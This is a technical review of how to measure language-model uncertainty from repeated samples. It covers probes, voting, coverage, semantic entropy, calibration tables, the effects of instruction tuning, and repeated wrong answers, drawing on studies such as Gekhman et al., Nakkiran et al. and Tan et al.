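For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues found that, for some of these questions, the probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong answer. In these cases, the model's hidden states distinguished the right answer from all the sampled wrong ones, even though the model almost never produced the right answer.

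The paper gives two figures for how often this happens. The introduction says that in 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer first although the model had never generated it. The results section gives 7.2%, counting only questions that meet three conditions:

- none of the 1,000 samples was correct
- the reference answer had a likelihood below 0.01
- the probe put every correct answer above every wrong one

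The condition on likelihood can't explain much of the difference. An answer with a likelihood of 0.01 would be missing from 1,000 samples only about four times in 100,000, so almost every answer that never appeared meets this condition. A more likely explanation is that the 9% includes questions where the model gave the right answer in other words. The reference wording was missing for 64% of questions, but all the samples were wrong for only 56%, so about 8% had a correct answer in a different wording. For the Volvo question, for example, the samples never included "Volvo Buses" but did include "Volvo", which the grader accepted, so the question fails the first of the three conditions.

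Some of the 7.2% could also be luck. It is about one in eight of the questions with no correct sample. A random ranking would put the reference answer first about once in 21 tries if the list contains 20 wrong answers, and once in five if it contains only four. The probe's higher K across all the pairs suggests that luck doesn't explain all of it, but the share that isn't due to luck is probably somewhat lower than 7.2%.

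Gekhman and colleagues tested no models larger than 9 billion parameters because of the cost. No one seems to have repeated the full 1,000-sample experiment on larger models, but several studies have compared probes with outputs across model sizes.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, studied OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. They wrote multiple-choice questions about subjects that appeared exactly once in that text. Accuracy rose from 53.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 60.9% at 13 billion and 68.2% at 32 billion, while a linear probe's score stayed between 82% and 84%. The gap between accuracy and probe score narrowed because the models' answers improved. The researchers warn that the two measures aren't directly comparable, so the narrowing is more informative than the size of the gap. Choosing from a list of options is also easier than producing an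 answer.

*LUMOS* also provides evidence on whether P(True) might work better in larger models. On questions from academic texts in the training data, the models judged their own answers correctly 28% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 84% at 32 billion. But for events after the training data ended, the largest model's judgements were right only about 54% of the time, close to chance. A score based on a model's own judgement may therefore be least useful on questions about facts the model never learned.

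*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) reports a similar narrowing in a mythology test of 18 open models. As Llama 3 models grew from about 1 to 8 billion parameters, the score for correct output rose from 0.09 to 0.25 and the best probe score from 0.79 to 0.88. The gap between the two scores shrank in every model family but didn't close in any.

A probe can also succeed by detecting which questions are easy, without using information specific to a particular model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested this with probes that were given only the question. On complete test sets, a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness no better than another model's did. On factual questions where the models disagreed, its own hidden states predicted better, including for a model with 32 billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing answers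 to the same question, so the question's difficulty is the same for every answer.

### Coverage and lucky guesses

The perfect selector's score of 44.3% is the models' average coverage, the fraction of questions for which at least one sample is correct. Coverage cannot fall as samples are added, because a correct answer stays on the list once it has appeared. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) contrasts this with voting on mathematics problems, where accuracy levels off once it is clear which answer is most common.

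A model can reach high coverage by guessing at random. If it picks a film's country of origin at random from 200 countries, a single guess is right 0.5% of the time, but the chance that 1,000 guesses include the right country is 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%.

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, measured how much of a model's coverage simple guessing could match. Their guesser ignores the question and lists the most common answers to a set of training questions, in order of frequency. They also tried sampling a few answers from the model and guessing the rest.

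On 128 mathematics problems, 1,000 attempts gave these results for Llama 3 70B:

| Source of the 1,000 answers | Coverage |
| --- | --- |
| Common answers only | 73% |
| 10 samples from the model, then common answers | 91% |
| Samples from the model only | 97% |

Ten samples were thus enough to achieve three-quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. Much smaller models from the Pythia family did worse than guessing, although their coverage looked high by itself. Yona and colleagues report that Pythia-160M, the smallest of these models they mention, solved 0.27% of the problems with one attempt and 57% at least once in 10,000 attempts. They also read ten replies in which a larger Pythia model reached the right answer, and found faulty reasoning in nine.

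They repeated the comparison on factual questions from EntityQuestions, which Gekhman and colleagues also used. The models tested included Gemma 2 9B and Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The guesser used the most common answers to each type of question, such as the most common countries for a question about a country. With enough attempts, it covered more questions than sampling from the model did. Some types of question were hard for the models but had few possible answers, so a list of common answers soon included the right one.

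Gekhman and colleagues excluded questions about countries, languages and occupations for this reason, so guessing should inflate their coverage less. Still, they suggest that some of the correct answers their probe failed to pick were guesses. Better ranking could therefore raise accuracy from the practical methods' 22% to at most the perfect selector's 44%, and the realistic limit is probably lower.

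For comparison, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, drew 16 replies to each of 150 competition mathematics problems from three open reasoning models. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the replies included a correct answer 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the replies still included the right answer in 43% of cases. The equivalent figure in Gekhman and colleagues' test is only about 29%, despite 1,000 samples per question.

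Ma and Zhang also tried to correct wrong votes. When they drew eight more replies from the same model and accepted a different answer if at least six agreed on it, almost nothing changed. When they had the model write programs to solve the problem and applied the same rule to the programs' results, they corrected 2.6 votes per 100 and made no correct votes wrong. This method doesn't carry over to factual recall, because a program can't calculate who wrote a book, for example.

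### A better average with worse results on most questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that voting can lower accuracy on most questions while raising the average. The 198 questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice problems in biology, chemistry and physics. They test scientific reasoning, not recall, and the models reasoned in writing before answering. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question at temperature 0.7 and compared the expected accuracy of a 64-vote majority with that of a single sample:

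| Model | Average accuracy, one sample | Average accuracy, 64 votes | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

The last column counts any loss, however small. The averages could still rise because voting can raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. With four options, the right answer can lead with a probability barely above 25%, so voting can add almost 75 points. But if another option is more likely than the right answer, the right answer's probability must be below 50%, so voting can remove at most 50 points. The largest losses were within these limits, at 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, as were the largest improvements, at 66 and 70.

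Something similar must have happened in Gekhman and colleagues' recall test. Voting chose the right answer on 22.0% of their questions, so it can have improved on a random sample for at most about 22% of them. On another 22.3%, the right answer was on the list but didn't win, so voting reduced a small chance of being right to almost zero. Voting therefore hurt accuracy on about as many questions as it helped, but the gains were larger, so average accuracy rose by 8.7 points.

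Voting only on some questions could improve accuracy. Bahuguna calculated that choosing the best number of votes for each question, using the correct answers as a guide, would raise accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are somewhat too high because the same samples were used to choose the number of votes and to measure the result. Practical rules scored much lower. One rule accepted the leading answer if at least six of eight samples agreed and otherwise used 64 votes. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost the same as always using 64 votes, but needed fewer samples.

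The probability of the answer token was no better for identifying which of a question's samples was right. In a new set of samples from Qwen, Bahuguna measured the margin between the log-probabilities of the chosen option and the next most probable one. Even when a sample's answer differed from the most frequent answer, the chosen option was typically at least 700 million times as probable as the next one, because the preceding reasoning had already led to it. Correct samples had slightly larger margins than wrong ones across different questions, but Bahuguna found no clear difference among samples for the same question.

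## Reading the model's uncertainty from the ranked answers

When a vote picks a wrong answer, the other ranked answers may still show that it is doubtful. A user can then check the answer elsewhere, or a system can decline to answer. Both the user and the system need a number that measures how doubtful the answer is.

### Four measures

The top share is the share of the largest answer group, and the gap is the top share minus the second-largest share. The NLL of the top answer is minus the logarithm of that group's total likelihood. Entropy uses the whole list:

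H = −Σ P(G|q) ln P(G|q)

The sum runs over the answer groups G. *Semantic Uncertainty* named this quantity semantic entropy because each group collects strings with the same meaning. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. For two answers with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.33 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy, which is easier to picture.

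| Probabilities | Top share | Gap | NLL of top answer | Entropy | Equivalent number of equal answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.5, and fifty answers of 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 2.65 | 14 |
| Ten answers of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 10 |
| The Suez model | 0.30 | 0.06 | 1.20 | 1.67 | 5.3 |

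The second and third rows have the same top share. The third row is far more uncertain by entropy, but its larger gap makes its leading answer look much safer. The gap is useful for judging whether more samples could change the winner, and entropy for judging how scattered the answers are.

One can compute entropy from summed likelihoods or from shares of the samples. The version based on counts is usually called discrete semantic entropy, a name *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) uses for a variant that avoids summing over every possible meaning. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) instead uses the NLL of a single answer, which takes less computation. This measure is closely related to entropy, which is the average NLL of a sample's answer group.

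That average has to run over samples. *Semantic Uncertainty* prints a formula that averages over groups, which is correct only if each group counts once for every sample in it. Counting each group just once would give the 0.9 and 0.1 list a score of (0.11 + 2.30)/2 = 1.20 instead of 0.33.

Small lists also make a model look surer than it is. If a model gives ten answers equally often, lists of ten samples will have an average entropy of about 1.77 instead of the true 2.30, because some answers are missing and others repeat by chance. The top share is also too high, reaching at least 0.2, twice its true value, in all but about four of every 10,000 such lists. So it isn't fair to compare the entropy of a ten-sample list with that of a hundred-sample one.

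Likelihood distinguishes between high-probability answers better than count does. An answer with probability 0.95 appears in all ten of ten samples 60% of the time, and an answer with probability 0.999 nearly always does. Both answers then have a 100% share, but their NLLs are 0.05 and 0.001.

### Good ranking with the wrong numbers

A confidence measure is calibrated if answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the questions into bins by confidence and averages the differences between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy.

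AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen one it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Gekhman and colleagues' K also counts pairs, but it compares answers to one question. Suppose a model's top shares on four questions are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.93, and only the first two answers are right. The AUROC is 1, the highest possible value, even though the average confidence is 96% and the accuracy is 50%.

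A score can also be perfectly calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions whose chances of a right answer were spread evenly from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 for every question had an ECE of zero, because half the answers were right, but its AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance. A score equal to each question's exact chance of a right answer was also perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC was 0.83. It couldn't reach 1 because a question with a 60% chance of a right answer is still answered wrongly 40% of the time. An AUROC around 0.8 may therefore be close to the best possible on a given dataset for a score based on the question alone.

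Both faults raise the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). In the simulation, it was 0.25 for the constant score and 0.17 for the informative one.

### Building a calibration table

To find out what a top share means for a particular model, one needs questions with known answers:

1. Collect several hundred questions of the kind the system will face.
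2. Draw the same number of samples for each, with the prompt and settings that the system will use.
3. Group the answers, record the top share, and grade the top answer.
4. Sort the questions into bins by top share and compute the accuracy in each.

Here is a constructed example with 1,000 questions:

| Top share | Questions | Average top share | Right | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
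| 0.90 to 1.00 | 300 | 96% | 255 | 85% |
| 0.70 to 0.89 | 200 | 80% | 130 | 65% |
| 0.50 to 0.69 | 200 | 60% | 90 | 45% |
| 0.30 to 0.49 | 150 | 40% | 45 | 30% |
| Below 0.30 | 150 | 20% | 15 | 10% |

Accuracy rises with share, and the AUROC computed from these bins is 0.80. But the shares are higher than the accuracy in every bin. They average 65.8%, while only 53.5% of the answers are right, so the ECE is 12.3 points. Readers can use the table to correct for this, for example by treating a top share of about 80% from this model as a 65% chance of being right.

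The threshold for declining depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −p for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is c, the average score for answering is c − p(1 − c), which is above zero when c is more than p/(1 + p). With p = 1, the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, which in this table means a top share of at least 0.70. It then scores 385 − 115 = 270 points, and answering the next bin as well would lower the score to 250. With p = 3, the required accuracy is 75%, and the system should answer only in the top bin. With p = 9, the required accuracy is 90%, and the system should decline everything.

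A target for overall accuracy gives a different threshold. Above a top share of 0.70, 77% of the answers are right, which would meet a target of 75%. But the answers between 0.70 and 0.89 are right only 65% of the time. The overall figure is higher because it includes the easier questions in the top bin.

The accuracy in the second bin has a standard error of about 3 points, so a threshold needs checking on a fresh set of questions. It will also need to be reset if the model, prompt, temperature or grouping method changes. No threshold on the top share can separate answers that all have a share of 1. As *TrAC* (2026) points out, when the vote is unanimous, a repeated error gets the same confidence as a right answer.

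### Repetition or likelihood

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, compared repetition with the likelihood of the output as a way to decide when a model should decline to answer. They had Google's PaLM answer from memory, took its greedy answer, and drew 10 more answers at temperature 0.5. They measured repetition as the fraction of those 10 that matched the greedy answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. They also tried a form of P(True), which did worse than both repetition and likelihood.

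The questions came from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Cole and colleagues separated the searches that human annotators had judged clear from the ambiguous ones, known as AmbigQA. They also ran the tests on the searches using Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of the model. The last column gives the largest percentage of questions the system could answer with at least 80% accuracy, starting with those it was most confident about.

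| Model and questions | Measure | AUROC | ECE | Answered at 80% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM, clear searches | Likelihood | 0.843 | 0.141 | 44.2% |
| | Repetition | 0.830 | 0.103 | 45.4% |
| PaLM, TriviaQA | Likelihood | 0.826 | 0.205 | 87.6% |
| | Repetition | 0.844 | 0.052 | 88.1% |
| PaLM, ambiguous searches | Likelihood | 0.731 | 0.316 | 17.4% |
| | Repetition | 0.821 | 0.120 | 26.2% |
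| Flan-PaLM, clear searches | Likelihood | 0.833 | 0.098 | 70.7% |
| | Repetition | 0.797 | 0.137 | 71.2% |
| Flan-PaLM, ambiguous searches | Likelihood | 0.698 | 0.356 | 27.3% |
| | Repetition | 0.794 | 0.137 | 52.9% |

Cole and colleagues conclude that repetition is a more reliable measure of the model's uncertainty than likelihood. The difference is large for ambiguous questions. On clear search queries, however, likelihood ranked the questions slightly better with both models, and the percentages of questions answered were almost equal.

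Part of the difference on ambiguous questions comes from what each measure covers. On these questions, the model wrote out one interpretation of the question and then answered it. Repetition was measured on the final answers only, while the likelihood also included the interpretation. Cole and colleagues note that the interpretation's length interferes with the likelihood score. The likelihood of the answer alone, averaged over interpretations, might have done much better.

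Sampling at temperature 0.5 also tends to raise the leading answer's share. This may partly explain repetition's lower ECE on TriviaQA, since the increase could offset the share the leading answer loses when exact matching counts its other wordings as separate answers.

Repetition is a coarse measure with ten samples, since it can take only eleven values. Reducing the samples from ten to three lowered its AUROC for PaLM from 0.830 to 0.789 on the clear searches and from 0.821 to 0.769 on the ambiguous ones. The likelihood needs no extra samples.

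Later comparisons mostly favour counts, but they tend to use longer outputs. On school mathematics, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* found an AUROC of 0.891 for repetition and 0.694 for length-normalised likelihood, although their ECEs were nearly equal at 0.054 and 0.056. Repetition also came first on the paper's other datasets. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) favours semantic confidence over token confidence on scientific questions, but its token-level test uses the probability of the final answer label, even for models that reason first. That probability can be close to 1 whichever answer the reasoning has reached, as in the Suez example with two chains of thought.

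*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) also criticizes likelihood for matching correctness poorly when an answer has several valid wordings. Adding up the likelihoods of all the wordings removes that weakness, so there is little reason to expect counts to beat this sum for direct answers of a word or two.

### SimpleQA's test with 100 samples

In 2024, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether frequent answers are right, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. They sampled answers at temperature 1 and kept only the most frequent answer to each question. They then sorted the questions by how often that answer appeared, divided them into 30 equal groups, and plotted accuracy against the answer's share of the samples. If the plot included all 4,326 questions, each group held about 144, enough to measure its accuracy to within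 about 4 percentage points.

Accuracy rose with an answer's share of the repeated responses in every model, and o1-preview came closest to calibration. The larger model of each pair was better calibrated than the smaller. In a companion test, all four models gave their confidence as a percentage and consistently overstated it.

These models are now two years old, so the exact curves are mainly of historical interest. The result is still notable because o1-preview reasoned before answering and had a lot of training beyond text prediction, and both tend to harm calibration in later experiments.

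### Why base models are calibrated and tuned ones often are not

The broadest study of top shares is *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025). They ran more than 650 evaluations on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions each from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems. Every prompt contained five worked examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, after a passage of reasoning.

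For each question, the researchers drew 50 samples at temperature 1. On the factual sets, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters compared the answers and grouped those with the same meaning. The researchers used the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the confidence, and the grade of that answer as the outcome. They measured calibration with a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that replaces the bins with a smooth average.

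Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on both factual and mathematical questions when they answered directly. Answering in a phrase or a sentence made little difference, and models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest. More accurate models were not better calibrated. A small model can be wrong on most of SimpleQA and still be calibrated if its top answers have correspondingly low shares.

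Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because their top shares were too high. To see which kind of training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was the base model, and the second had been trained further on example replies, still with the text-prediction objective. The third was the second with added training by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. The third was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were much closer to calibration.

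*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that instruction tuning worsened calibration. Across six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points on average. Putting the question in the chat format that the tuned models normally use added another 2.7 points of ECE.

**The argument from training loss.** Text prediction trains a model to minimise its average NLL on real text, called the loss. Suppose there is a set of questions on which a model's top answer has a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Its loss from choosing between the top answer and everything else is

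−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696

If the model lowered the top answer's probability to 0.6 and raised the others in proportion, this would fall to 0.673. A similar adjustment can reduce the loss whenever confidence and accuracy differ. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's top shares are perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment, based only on the top share, would reduce the loss.

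They then assume that training finds savings that are easy to learn, which is plausible, but they don't prove it for real models. How easy a saving is to learn depends on how the model writes its answer. To make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, the model has to change the probabilities of its first token. It can do so only if its internal calculations already indicate, from the question alone, how likely it is to end up at "Paris". That is a modest requirement when the model answers directly, but if a mathematics problem takes a page of working, the answer may be unpredictable until most of the page is written.

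Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 base models on school mathematics. They trained a small set of extra weights for each model to predict the spread of its final answers from the question alone. Where this prediction was accurate, the calibration error was low. The prediction failed mainly when the model reasoned before answering. The test doesn't use the correct answers, so easy questions alone don't explain the relationship.

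The argument doesn't guarantee calibration after preference training or reinforcement learning, because neither minimises that loss. This fits Wagner and Abend's point that a model rewarded only for being right should put all its probability on its best guess. The argument also assumes that the questions resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't expect calibration on a set such as TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions.

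Base models became underconfident on the mathematics sets when they reasoned before answering. For the base version of Qwen3 14B on competition-style problems, the calibration error was about 0.03 or less for direct answers and 0.20 after reasoning. This happens because accuracy under voting is measured on the most common answer, while confidence is the share of chains that reach that answer. If 60% of a model's chains reach the right answer on every problem and the rest scatter across different wrong answers, the most common answer is always right but its confidence is only 0.6. The instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on the harder set.

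Nakkiran and colleagues didn't test reasoning on TriviaQA or SimpleQA. Reasoning may do less harm there, because it often can't change which facts a model recalls.

### Could string matching explain the o1-preview result?

The two studies grouped answers differently. OpenAI matched exact strings, so different wordings of the same answer counted as separate answers. This can only lower the top answer's share, which can make an overconfident model look calibrated.

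Suppose a model gives one date in 80% of its samples and is right on 60% of such questions, so its confidence is 20 points too high. If three-quarters of those samples have the date as "October 23, 2018" and the rest have it as "23 October 2018", exact matching counts them as different answers. The top share falls to 60%, the same as the accuracy, so the plot doesn't show the overconfidence.

SimpleQA leaves some room for this. About 33% of its answers are dates and 24% are people, who may be named with or without a middle name. Another 15% are numbers and 10% are places. The prompt requested the answer in a separate field, which discourages whole sentences, but it didn't specify a date format.

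A rough calculation suggests that splitting has a limited effect. If every date lost a fifth of its top share to a second format and no other answer lost anything, an average top share of 50% would fall to about 47%. Splitting would have to be much more common to hide overconfidence of 10 or 20 points. It also can't easily explain why o1-preview looked better calibrated than GPT-4o. OpenAI grouped both models' answers in the same way, so o1-preview would have had to vary its wording more.

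Refusals could also affect the calibration results. When asked each question once, o1-preview declined 9.2% of SimpleQA questions and GPT-4o only 1.0%. If the calibration plot excluded declined questions, it would have left out some of those on which o1-preview was most likely to be overconfident. Wei and colleagues don't describe how they handled refusals.

Part of o1-preview's good calibration may come from the string matching, but probably not most of it. Someone with the stored samples could check by regrouping them by meaning and redrawing the plot. The top answers' shares would either stay the same or rise. Some accuracies might rise too, where splitting a correct answer by wording had put a wrong answer first. The good calibration is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' argument, which predicts when calibration should appear but doesn't rule it out elsewhere.

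### When a question has several right answers

All these measures count more varied answers as more uncertainty, but a question can have more than one right answer. Park and Cho give the example "Name a way to measure the Hubble constant" (the rate at which the universe expands). One right answer uses exploding stars and pulsating stars whose brightness reveals their distance. Another uses the time delays between several images of the same quasar (a very bright galactic core), which form when a galaxy between the quasar and Earth bends its light. A model that gives each of these answers half the time is always right, yet it has the same entropy, 0.69 nats, as a model that splits its answers evenly between two invented methods and is always wrong.

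Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from having several valid answers and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* treats the entropy of a single model's answers as aleatoric, as do Park and Cho. Both define epistemic uncertainty as how far the answers would differ between models that fit the training data equally well. But a model that has never learned a fact can also give many different answers, which is why entropy helps to detect errors. *Kernel Language Entropy* doesn't try to separate the two kinds, on the grounds that both contribute to mistakes.

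Sources sometimes disagree when only one answer can be true. Some web pages give Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and others give August 27. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 1,094 such questions in a test called ElephantBench. They kept a question only if independent sources supported both answers and human reviewers approved it.

Thirty-two models each answered every question once, and each reply was checked for every documented answer. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both documented answers on 52.4% of the questions, only one on 45.3%, and neither or an incorrect one on the rest. On 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave both.

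Because Pan and colleagues took one reply per question, their results don't show how repeated samples would split. But they suggest that a model can recall one side of a disagreement without the other. The model might then give August 26 in all 100 samples, and the entropy would be zero even though the sources conflict. In a collection of web text, models gave both answers more often when more documents supported the less common one. So whether a list shows a disagreement may depend on how often the less common answer appeared in training.

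Questions with more than one right answer also distort a calibration table. Suppose a model gives each of two right answers half the time. If the grader accepts both, the top answer's share is 50% and the accuracy is 100%. If the grader accepts only one, the model looks calibrated across many such questions, even though all its answers were right.

### Telling ambiguity from ignorance

The simplest test is to make the question more specific and sample again. For example, Park and Cho suggest asking for a way to measure the Hubble constant using quasars. If nearly all the samples now give the same answer, the earlier spread came from the question being too broad. If the answers are still scattered, the model probably hasn't learned the fact.

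Cole and colleagues express the same idea as a formula, in which d is an interpretation of the question:

P(a|q) = Σ P(a|d) × P(d|q)

Suppose a question has two equally likely readings, and for each reading the model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, with all four answers different. The total entropy is 1.02 nats, of which 0.69 comes from the choice of reading and 0.33 from doubt about the answer given the reading. Only the 0.33 is a reason to distrust the model, because asking the user which reading they meant would remove the rest.

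Another test adds the model's first answer to the prompt and asks again. Park and Cho use a version of this from earlier work by Yadkori and colleagues. It assumes that, for someone who had the facts, a first answer would not affect the second, so any dependence between them indicates ignorance. Mutual information measures the dependence:

I = Σ P(a₁, a₂) ln [P(a₁, a₂) / (P(a₁) P(a₂))]

The sum runs over all pairs of a first and second answer. If a model gives two answers equally often and the second answer doesn't depend on the first, every pair has probability 0.25 and I is zero. If the second answer repeats the first 80% of the time, I is 0.19 nats, and if it always does, I is 0.69 nats.

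The assumption can fail for the questions the test is meant to identify. A model with accurate information about both ways to measure the Hubble constant might name one and then, when asked again, the other. If it always switched, the value of I would also be 0.69, and the test would wrongly classify the model as ignorant of the answer. Checking the pairs of answers helps, since switching between two correct answers is harmless. Park and Cho include the measure to illustrate their sampling method and don't recommend it over others.

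Cole and colleagues had little success detecting ambiguous questions automatically from the samples. Their best method classified 58% of questions correctly, while always guessing "ambiguous" would have scored 53%. They suggest that almost every question is somewhat ambiguous out of context. For example, someone who asks "Where is the World Cup going to be?" could want to know the country or, if they live in that country, the cities. For a short list, a person can detect ambiguity more reliably by reading the top two answers and checking whether both could be right.

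## When the model repeats the same wrong answer

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.99. The answer appears about 99 times in 100 samples, its NLL is 0.01, and the entropy of the list is close to zero. A right answer with the same probability would produce the same kind of list, so you can't use either ranking to tell whether the answer is right.

Drawing more samples makes the wrong answer look more reliable. If 100 samples all agree, the other answers probably have a combined probability below about 3%, and if 1,000 agree, below about 0.3%. The larger sample gives a better estimate of how often the model gives the answer, but it isn't evidence that the answer is true.

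Agreement between samples does help, up to a point. Suppose that, in an invented set of 100 questions, the model always gives the right answer on 60 and always repeats the same wrong answer on 10. On each of the other 30, it gives one wrong answer half the time and many rare wrong answers the rest of the time. A single sample is right 60% of the time. When two samples agree, they are right 77% of the time, and when five agree, 85%. Accuracy levels off at 86% because requiring more samples to agree filters out the 30 questions with varying answers but not the 10 with a repeated wrong answer.

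### How often it happens

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these repeated mistakes self-consistent errors. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5 with no cut-off. A natural language inference model checked whether the answers meant the same thing. They counted a wrong greedy answer as self-consistent if all 15 samples agreed with it, and as inconsistent otherwise. Llama 3.1 70B graded the answers, and a manual check of 300 grades found one mistake.

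One study tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

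Tan and colleagues then tested how well several scores separate wrong answers from right ones. They made one set with only inconsistent errors and another with only self-consistent errors, with equal numbers of wrong answers and of right answers in each. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA:

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
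| Average token log-probability | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. These errors have an entropy of zero, so a right answer can at best tie with them. If 90% of the right answers are also unanimous, the AUROC is 0.45, because ties count as half. Semantic entropy scored below 0.5 in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The scores slightly above 0.5 presumably arise because Tan and colleagues calculated entropy from ten samples instead of the 15 that defined the errors.

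The declines for P(True) and the probes are more informative because they don't follow from the definition. They suggest that these errors are also harder to detect from a model's hidden states or its judgement of its own answer.

### What the low temperature and the demand for unanimity do

The measured number of self-consistent errors depends heavily on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers and gives the wrong one a higher probability. The table shows the chance that all 15 samples give the wrong answer.

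| Share of the wrong answer at temperature 1 | 15 out of 15 at temperature 1 | 15 out of 15 at temperature 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 4% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 21% | 83% |
| 0.95 | 46% | 96% |
| 0.99 | 86% | over 99% |

At temperature 0.5, an error that the model makes in 90% of its ordinary samples will usually count as self-consistent. At temperature 1, it usually wouldn't, and the list would include other answers. So some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted would probably be detectable at the higher temperature.

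At low temperature, there are also fewer questions that a model gets right only some of the time. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, took one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5 from three base models. Only 3–5% of questions got a mix of right and wrong answers. In Gekhman and colleagues' test with 1,000 samples at temperature 1, about 36% did, although the questions and models were different and a larger sample is more likely to include a rare right or wrong answer.

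Requiring unanimity, by contrast, undercounts consistent errors. A wrong answer that appears in 14 of 15 samples counts as inconsistent, though most users would trust it. Grouping mistakes have the same effect. If the inference model wrongly separated 1% of samples from the rest, about 14% of truly unanimous errors would count as inconsistent.

The strict cut-off also makes the trend with model size harder to interpret. If larger models concentrate their probability on fewer answers, some errors that were scattered in a small model will become unanimous in a large one. The number of unanimous errors can then stay the same even if the large model corrects other repeated errors. Plotting how often each model gives its most common wrong answer to a question would show whether this happens.

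Models do repeat wrong answers at temperature 1. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 graduate students, who drew 50 samples per question on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same content on only 56% of a smaller set of questions. Open factual questions have no options to shuffle, so the rate of repeated errors may be quite different there.

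### Where repeated errors come from

Tan and colleagues suggest two causes, widespread misconceptions in the training text and biases from later training, but they didn't test either. Other studies provide evidence for both and for a third cause, in which the model gives a more familiar fact instead of the right one.

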